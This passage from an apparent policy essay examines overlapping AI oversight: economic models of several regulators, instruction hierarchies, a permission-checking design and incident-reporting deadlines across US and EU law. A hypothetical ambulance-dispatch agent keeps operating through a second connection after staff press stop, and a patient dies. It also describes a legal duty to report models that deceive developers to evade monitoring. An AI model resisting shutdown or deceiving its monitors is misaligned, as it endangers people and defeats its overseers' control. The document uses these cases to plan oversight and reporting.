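A veto can also change what people submit. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency whose overseer can only reject new rules and sees only part of the agency's effort. In this model, oversight can improve the rules, but it also leads the agency to put too much effort into work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. An AI company that needs approval might similarly spend more time polishing its safety report and less time looking for ways to make its own model fail.

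### How several overseers can weaken incentives

The arithmetic assumes that each overseer takes the same care however many others there are. It also leaves out how a company responds when it answers to several authorities at once. Economists study these problems as common agency, in which several principals (those who want something done) try to influence one agent (the one who does it).

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presents a general model in which several principals separately offer one agent rewards that depend on the result. The principals can see the result but not how hard the agent worked, and the agent responds to the total reward. The paper gives overlapping government agencies as one example, and describes a hypothetical case in which several levels of government tax one firm while trying to influence how much it pollutes.

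In the model, the combined rewards always get the agent's chosen action done at the lowest possible cost, but it may be the wrong action. If there are J principals, each one weighs only 1/J of the gain from extra effort against the full extra cost of encouraging it. The paper proves that the agent then works less hard than it would if the principals cooperated, but only in a special case where, among other conditions, getting more effort requires a wider gap between the agent's high and low rewards. More generally, the paper shows only that the principals usually do worse than they would by cooperating. The problem disappears if the agent is indifferent to risk, because hidden effort would then cause no loss to cooperating principals either.

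This result may not fully apply when the principals are AI regulators. In the model, stronger incentives cost the principals more, but a regulator doesn't pay the fines it imposes. Several regulators could therefore push a company too hard or not hard enough.

Bernheim and Whinston suggest two remedies besides direct cooperation. A "principals' principal" could reward the principals so that each takes account of the others' interests. For regulators, this might be a ministry that judged them all on the total harm they prevented. Alternatively, the principals could deal with the agent only through an intermediary, a little like a lead authority in EU privacy law. In the model, the intermediary fails if the principals can still bypass it.

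Another problem arises when the agent knows something the principals don't. For example, a company knows how much a safety measure really costs and has a reason to exaggerate. An overseer can discourage this by demanding less effort from companies that report high costs and also paying them less, so that a company with low costs gains little by pretending its costs are high. But the overseer then gets less safety work from the companies whose costs really are high.

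In the 1990s, the economists David Martimort and Lars Stole showed that having several principals increases this loss of effort, as *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) explains. In Gailmard's own model, each of two overseers makes its own deduction without allowing for the other's. Suppose a little more effort is worth 10 to the overseers together, and each overseer deducts 2. A single overseer would get the company to keep working until the next bit of effort costs 8. With two overseers, the company stops at 6. If an audit reveals the true cost, the overseers don't need the deduction and the loss of effort disappears.

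### An inspection nobody pays for

Suppose an inspection of an AI system costs 12 and is worth 10 to each of two authorities, because both can read the results. A single authority responsible for both interests would pay 12 to gain 20. But neither separate authority will pay 12 to gain 10, so the inspection doesn't happen.

| Cost of the inspection | What two separate authorities do | What a single authority would do |
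|---|---|---|
| 8 | One inspects and the other reads the results for free | Inspect |
| 12 | Neither inspects | Inspect |
| 25 | Neither inspects | Not inspect |

In this example, Gailmard gave both overseers an interest in the same project and nothing to disagree about, to show that their number alone can weaken oversight. If an inspection always finds the truth, the overseers inspect too little whenever one costs more than it is worth to one of them but less than it is worth to both together.

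They could agree to pay 6 each, but without an agreement, each would rather wait for the other to pay. An inspection may also bring an authority a benefit it doesn't have to share, such as good publicity. If the publicity is worth 3 to one authority, it gains 13 and will pay the full 12. This may be one reason so many regulators acted on Grok, which was in the news everywhere. A dull fault in hospital software would offer less publicity.

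In Gailmard's model, sharing information makes the waiting problem worse, and better inspections can too. If one authority's inspection has an 80% chance of finding a fault, an independent repeat by the other adds only 16 percentage points, for a total of 96%, so the other authority has little reason to do it.

The Cruise case suggests that regulators should share their files. They would do better if they also agreed in advance who will inspect what, because each might ask fewer questions of its own if it always received the others' files.

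Landa and Le Bihan modelled a hierarchy of overseers and found that there are always conditions under which adding one more makes the agent work harder. Adding one can also be worth the cost. Their result is about a chain of command, so it applies better to managers inside one company than to separate regulators.

### The defence of overlap

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that politicians who try to save money by removing duplication could be making government less reliable. He begins with a flight that had a rudder problem, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau calls an airliner "a very redundant system", meaning that it has more parts than it strictly needs, and credits the redundancy for its reliability.

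Landau also thought that duplication helps organisations notice their mistakes. If an organisation had only the fewest possible parts, "error could not be detected", according to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The blog post applies this argument to the F-35 fighter, because the Pentagon committed to one programme and had no alternative to compare it with. Similarly, if two regulators test the same chatbot separately and get different results, they know that at least one test needs rechecking.

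A second regulator adds protection if either one can stop a dangerous AI system alone, but gets in the way if both have to agree to stop it. Similarly, a second hydraulic system makes an aircraft safer if either system can move the controls, but more dangerous if the aircraft needs both.

Backups can also cause false alarms. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both types of error and applied it to NASA before and after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. For a shuttle, the two errors are launching when it is unsafe and not launching when it is safe. An extra official who can stop the launch makes an unsafe launch less likely and a needless delay more likely, as an extra veto does in the arithmetic above.

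Regulators have their own opinions and can decide how hard to work, unlike backup parts in an aircraft. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a politician who decides how many agencies should do a task. Using several can help if their goals differ from the politician's, but it helps less if even one agency has roughly the same goals as the politician. Several agencies can also achieve less than one if each leaves the work to the others. A politician who can take the task away from an agency may not need a spare at all.

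A legislature that suspects its AI regulator of being too friendly to industry has a reason to create a second one. If the legislature trusts its regulator, it would probably do better to spend the money on more inspectors.

There is also a democratic argument for a single line of command. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces it to Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that ministers can be held responsible only if it is clear who commands whom. Voters angry about a dangerous chatbot need to know which minister to blame, but when four regulators oversee it, each minister can blame another.

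### Shared jurisdiction in law

Overlapping authority is common in American government. According to figures cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, the average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies and has about two and a half clauses that give more than one body authority over the same regulatory activity.

Legal scholars have mostly tried to make overlap work rather than abolish it. Jacob Gersen wrote about overlapping jurisdiction in 2006, and *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) examined why lawmakers create it so often and why it is so hard to remove. "Shared regulatory space" includes agencies with different duties that affect the same problem, as well as agencies whose duties are literally duplicated.

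Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies will not solve the problems that overlap creates. This seems right about disagreements over aims, since a combined privacy and safety regulator would still have some staff who wanted chatbot logs deleted and others who wanted them kept. But its director could choose between them, so the operator would receive one order. This advantage of merging is greatest where direct conflicts are likely.

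As alternatives to merging agencies, they describe duties to consult one another, formal agreements and joint policymaking. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended similar tools based on their study. A formal agreement could set who carries out the inspection that costs 12 and how the authorities divide the bill. Many agencies already coordinate without a legal duty, but an agency under pressure can easily drop a voluntary arrangement.

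There are fewer empirical tests of overlap than theories about it. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public–private partnerships in China, in which private contractors deliver public projects. They found that contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly. The duplicated paperwork that Etemad found in Canada also suggests that overlap is expensive.

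Both studies measured the burden on organisations but not the harm that overlapping authorities prevented, so they can't show whether the burden was worthwhile. Researchers would need to compare similar systems under one authority and under several, and count missed dangers as well as wrongly blocked products. The contractors' costs are also weak evidence about AI, because a construction project and a chatbot need very different kinds of supervision.

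### One AI regulator or many?

The arguments for dispersed AI oversight are mostly about expertise. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) warns that a single regulator for every sector could be "impractical and counterproductive". The same general principle of fairness may apply everywhere, but a fairness test for a hospital's AI would differ from one for a telephone company's. Each sector's existing regulator is likely to understand that difference better than a new central body.

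Existing regulators also have more influence over the companies they supervise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 25 of 101 legal and policy instruments covered a single sector, such as finance or health. All 25 came from ten of the jurisdictions, while the other ten used only general AI instruments. A bank will usually take its regulator's guidance seriously because it needs to keep its licence. But that influence may not extend to the company that built the bank's AI model, which may not need a licence.

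Britain is extending financial supervision to important suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a regime under which these suppliers face annual self-assessments, scenario tests and incident-handling exercises. It identifies serious obstacles to using this regime for AI companies. Many of the companies are foreign, and their governments may object. The people best able to analyse a model may all work for its developer. If every country's regulators imposed a similar regime, a developer could also face "multiple, overlapping and contradictory regulation".

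Those objections support at least some central oversight. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that dispersed systems cope badly with shocks that affect everyone, and proposes central mechanisms such as independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence. But it also warns that too much centralisation creates single points of failure. If the only regulator makes a mistake, nobody else can correct it.

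The best division of oversight work probably depends on the task. If twenty authorities oversee the same model, a central body could run the basic test once and send them the results, so that they don't each have to pay for it. Each authority could keep its own power to stop the system locally, since it may need to act quickly. But if all twenty relied on the central test, their approvals would provide little more assurance than a single approval. Paying two or three of them to run their own tests with different methods would be a fairly cheap way to catch what the central body missed.

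## How can an operator run one system under several sets of rules?

The operator of an AI system has to obey every authority with power over the system. It can do this in four basic ways: apply the strictest rule everywhere, run regional versions, apply different rules to different users or tasks, or withdraw from a territory.

### Four methods and their limits

xAI applied one strict rule everywhere on 14 January 2026, when it blocked Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people for all users. The company then had one set of filters to test, and users gained nothing by pretending to be in another country. The cost of this method falls on people in lenient countries, who lose something their own law allows. Few people would miss Grok's fake nudes, but the cost would be much higher if a chatbot stopped discussing abortion worldwide because one government objected.

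This method works only if one rule is stricter than the other, so it can't help an operator that must both keep and delete the same log.

xAI's later block on pornographic content used a regional version, because it applied only to people with British internet addresses. A company that does this has to test two versions after each update. Some users will also get round the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location. Regional versions also can't resolve a conflict over a single record that falls under two authorities, such as the foreign patient's log in the earlier hospital example.

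American military contractors now have to apply different rules to different tasks, because the ban on Claude covers only their work for the Department of War. They therefore need separate tools and records for each kind of work. This method fails when the same piece of work is for both military and civilian customers, such as a program sold to both an airline and the air force.

In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek partially withdrew from South Korea by removing its chatbot app from app stores there after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, but DeepSeek gained no new app users there for about ten weeks, until it restored the app on 28 April. The withdrawal didn't settle what should happen to data DeepSeek already held. In April the regulator found that the company had sent users' prompts to a firm in China without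 their consent, and told it to have the prompts deleted.

An operator can choose between these methods by looking at what each rule applies to. A regional version suits a rule about people in one country, and a restriction by task suits a rule about a particular use. A rule about how a developer trains a model will usually affect everybody, because all the versions share the same model. Withdrawal makes most sense when an operator can't meet a rule at all, or when meeting it would make the product worse for everyone else.

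### Attaching each rule to its source

An AI agent may have to apply several authorities' rules within a single task. If the operator writes them all into the agent's instructions as one long text, staff might struggle to tell which came from a law, a contract or a manager's preference, and might leave a rule in place long after the authority has withdrawn it.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes recording each rule separately. The record gives the rule's source, the test for a breach, the point at which software applies the test, and what happens if the agent fails it. It also puts the rule in one of three classes. A hard rule blocks an action, a soft rule triggers a correction such as slowing the agent down, and an escalation rule sends the case to a person. Software outside the model enforces the rules, so the model can't get past them just by arguing persuasively.

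The design also records whose permission an action needs. Like the economists who study common agency, Besanson calls those an agent acts for its principals. The paper distinguishes two kinds of action:

- *all-of*: every relevant principal must give permission, so each has a veto
- *any-of*: permission from one qualified principal is enough

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent is preparing to buy a €60,000 ultrasound scanner from a new supplier. The hospital makes this purchase an all-of action, so the head of radiology must request the scanner, a manager must approve it and the finance office must release the money. If the finance office withdraws its permission before the agent places the order, the software blocks the purchase even if the other two still agree.

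In an emergency, such as a scanner breaking down during a busy night, the hospital might instead let any senior doctor authorise a short rental. It would have to declare this any-of rule in advance and specify which doctors qualify. Otherwise the software would require everybody's permission, which is the safer default for spending money but a poor one for stopping a dangerous machine.

Permissions can shrink but not grow as agents pass work to one another. For example, the head of radiology might be allowed to spend €80,000, the purchasing agent €60,000 and a second agent that places orders only €20,000. The second agent also inherits the purchasing agent's rules, so the purchasing agent can't avoid a restriction by delegating the task.

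When two hard rules leave no permitted action, the software sends the case to a person. Besanson opposes letting agents negotiate a solution, because nobody could audit it properly. For escalated cases, the design ranks regulators' rules above contracts and contracts above internal policies, and it breaks ties using an order the operator chose before deployment. That order determines what the software does when two regulators disagree, but it gives the operator no legal excuse for disobeying either of them.

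Another gap in this design is that a hard rule can block an action the agent proposes but can't make the agent act. A person or a separate process would have to carry out an order to repair a fault immediately.

Besanson tested the design in a simulation of 1,000 purchases, repeated 50 times. When the simulated company checked orders only afterwards, an average of 26.8 orders above €50,000 went through without the required approval, compared with none under SARC. Two simpler systems also let none through, so the result mostly shows the value of checking before the agent acts.

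The zero also depended on perfect checks. When the tests missed 10% of breaches and enforcement failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 orders got through. SARC also sent about 160 cases per 1,000 orders to people, which is 16 hours of work at the six minutes per case that the simulation assumed. A real hospital's figures could be very different, particularly if hackers tried to trick the agent.

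### How two developers rank instructions

Checks like these can't cover everything a model is told, so how the model is trained to handle conflicting instructions also matters. The table compares OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) and Anthropic's constitution (January 2026), which describe how each company wants its models to behave. "Customer" means a company that builds a product on the model.

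| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Order of authority | OpenAI's own rules, then the customer's, then the user's, then default guidelines | Anthropic, then the customer, then the user, as a rough order of trust |
| Two instructions from the same customer conflict | The later one normally replaces the earlier one | The model should lean towards the more cautious one |
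| Instructions inside web pages, files and tool results | No authority by default | Information to consider, not orders |
| Law | The model must not engage in illegal activity | The rule of law is one of several values to weigh; the model must not help a customer act clearly illegally against users |

A customer could therefore give the same instructions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and get different behaviour. Suppose a hospital tells its chatbot never to give drug doses, and later adds an instruction to give them to nurses but leaves the first in place. OpenAI's ranking favours the later instruction, while Anthropic's favours refusing to give doses. A well-trained model might work out what the hospital meant in either case, but the hospital would do better to fix its instructions.

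OpenAI's ranking is closer to a chain of command. Anthropic relies more on judgement, although it gives high priority to Claude not undermining human oversight. If those overseeing a model disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making process has the final say. The company says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude's training and oversight, not because it is especially wise.

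Neither ranking includes a level for regulators or courts. If somebody pastes a genuine stop order into a chat, the model has no reliable way to check it and shouldn't treat it as a command. The order has to reach the developer or customer, who can change the instructions or switch the system off. Neither company specifies which country's law its model should follow when two laws conflict. That seems right for now, since the decision may need evidence and legal advice that a model doesn't have during a task.

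### One incident under three reporting laws

An operator may also have to report the same accident to several authorities, each with its own deadline. Three laws show how this would work for a large developer.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Both use the FRONTIER Act's training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. In March 2026, New York's governor signed the final text, which aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

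In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended EU AI Act, Article 73 on serious incidents is not among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't start until 2 December 2027 for uses such as ambulance dispatch. Article 73 can therefore have little practical effect before then. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another postponement.

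Suppose an American company trains a frontier model, builds an ambulance-dispatch agent on it and releases it in January 2028. The company runs the agent on its own servers for a French emergency service and for counties in New York and California. At 22:00 on Sunday 5 March, French dispatchers press the stop button, but the agent keeps redirecting ambulances through a second connection. A patient dies, and the dispatchers know of the death by midnight. The service phones the company at 08:00 on Monday and sends it the logs.

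| Latest time (Paris) | Who reports | Recipient | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | French emergency service | The developer first, then the French market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 26 |
| Before any change that could affect the evidence | Developer | AI Office | AI Act, Article 73(6) |
| Tuesday 7 March, 08:00 | Developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | SB 53 and RAISE Act: 24 hours |
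| Thursday 9 March, 08:00 | Developer | DIGIT, the New York office that runs the RAISE Act | RAISE Act: 72 hours |
| Wednesday 15 March | Developer | AI Office | AI Act, Article 73(4): 10 days after a death |
| Tuesday 21 March | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53: 15 days |

Under the European rules, the developer must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system caused it, and within ten days at the latest. In this case, it probably has to report on Monday. The ten days can also run from when the deployer found out, so the table counts from Sunday. Most other serious incidents have a 15-day limit, but the limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

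New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer concludes that a critical safety incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* therefore advises companies not to assume they can finish investigating before reporting.

A European report would normally go to the national authority where the incident happened, but this one goes to the AI Office because the same company developed the model and the system. The AI Office must then inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Dublin, the AI Office informs the Irish authority, so the French authority may depend on the emergency service for information. The developer may also have to send the AI Office a separate report about the underlying model. The Commission published a template for such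 reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

The three laws overlap here only because the agent kept running after people tried to stop it. In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. The act doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer's lawyers might dispute whether the term applies. If the agent had only misjudged how urgent a call was and one patient had died, the AI Act would still require a report, but the state laws probably wouldn't.

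New York can also require a report when Article 73 does not. It can do so if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The report can be required even if nobody is hurt, whereas Article 73 would apply only if the incident also led to one of the harms it covers.

The developer could meet every deadline by reporting to all the authorities on Monday. Following the strictest rule works here because an early report also satisfies later deadlines. All three laws let the developer correct or complete a first report, so it can report before it knows the cause. It should send every authority the same basic facts, with a record of when it learned each one. Cruise's separate briefings in San Francisco show how easily accounts can differ.

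The developer can't count on one authority to pass its report to the others. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack allows California to share reports with federal and state bodies but doesn't require it. New York's office can share reports it receives with other government bodies at its discretion. A large developer that reports late could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York and up to $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

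### Repairing the system without destroying evidence

On Monday afternoon, a New York judge orders the developer to fix the agent within 12 hours, because the county there depends on it. All three customers use the same software, so the fix would also change the system that European investigators want to examine.

Article 73(6) requires the developer to investigate without delay, but to inform the authorities before "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The literal text covers only investigations, not ordinary repairs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is broader and would require notice of any change that could harm the assessment, such as software updates, new settings, altered logs and disabled monitoring tools. No final version was known by early December 2026, but a developer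 would be wise to follow the draft.

The judge's order doesn't directly conflict with Article 73(6), because the developer has to inform the AI Office but needn't wait for its consent. It can obey both within the 12 hours:

1. Hand all calls to human dispatchers and cut the agent's connections.
2. Save the model version, instructions, settings, logs and the agent's working memory.
3. Send the AI Office an initial report that describes the planned repair.
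4. Repair a copy, test it and keep the original unchanged.

The second step needs care because restarting the agent could erase the working memory that shows why it kept going. If the agent ran on a customer's isolated network, the customer's staff would have to save the evidence, perhaps before anyone at the developer was awake.

Suppose the AI Office also ordered the developer to leave the European system untouched until inspectors arrived. Regional versions would solve this problem, because the developer could keep the French version switched off and repair only the New York one. The conflict would be much harder to resolve if the judge had sealed the case and forbidden the developer to tell anyone about the repair, because the developer could not both obey the judge and notify the AI Office. It should then ask the judge for permission to inform the AI Office before changing anything.

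Article 73 requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. These could include restricting or withdrawing the system, even after the repair. The developer might therefore restart the agent in New York on Tuesday and still be unable to use it in France the following week.

### What to settle before deployment

The emergency service and the developer should agree on five things before the agent takes its first call. They can't bind a regulator or court by contract, but they can ask the relevant authorities in advance how each wants to receive reports and give orders.

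**Who may stop the system.** Any one of several people should be able to stop the system alone, including the dispatcher on duty, the service's medical director and the developer's on-call engineer. A needless stop does less harm than a delayed one if people can take over the calls, so the emergency service must keep enough trained dispatchers on duty. The French service's stop button should stop the agent in France, while the developer's engineer should be able to stop it for every customer.

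Each authority's binding orders should take priority in its own territory. Company staff should follow those orders over the contract, and the contract over a manager's instruction. If they can't obey two authorities' orders at once, they should choose the action that protects life and is easiest to reverse, then tell both authorities and ask a court for relief. The company may still be penalized, but a record of its efforts may help, as it did for the Swiss company in *Rogers*.

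One named person should send all the reports to the authorities, with deputies for nights and holidays. The RAISE Act already requires large developers to give New York three contacts. The contract should require the emergency service to phone the developer within an hour of a serious incident. In the example, the service took ten hours to call, and all ten may count towards the European deadline.

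The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a provider should divide this sort of work among its own staff. The code separates responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and requires the provider to give the people responsible enough money, information and computing power. This division applies within one company, so the developer and the emergency service still need to agree on how to divide the work between them.

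Restarting the agent should require agreement from the medical director, the developer's head of safety, and any authority whose stop order is still in force. They should write down the conditions beforehand. For example, the repaired agent might have to obey the stop button in 1,000 simulated calls, including calls that use the second connection. If an authority hasn't ordered a stop, its failure to answer an email shouldn't block the restart.

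**How to rehearse.** National Law Review suggests a simulated incident to test whether staff recognise an event they have to report and reach the right people quickly. For the dispatch agent, the exercise should also include a shutdown. A dispatcher could press stop on a test copy at 3 a.m. on a Sunday while colleagues play two authorities giving opposite orders. The organisers would time how long the agent takes to stop, check that people can handle the calls for an hour and compare the draft reports for contradictions. They should also restore the agent from the saved evidence, since an untested backup may not work. The two organisations should repeat the exercise after any major update or change of staff.
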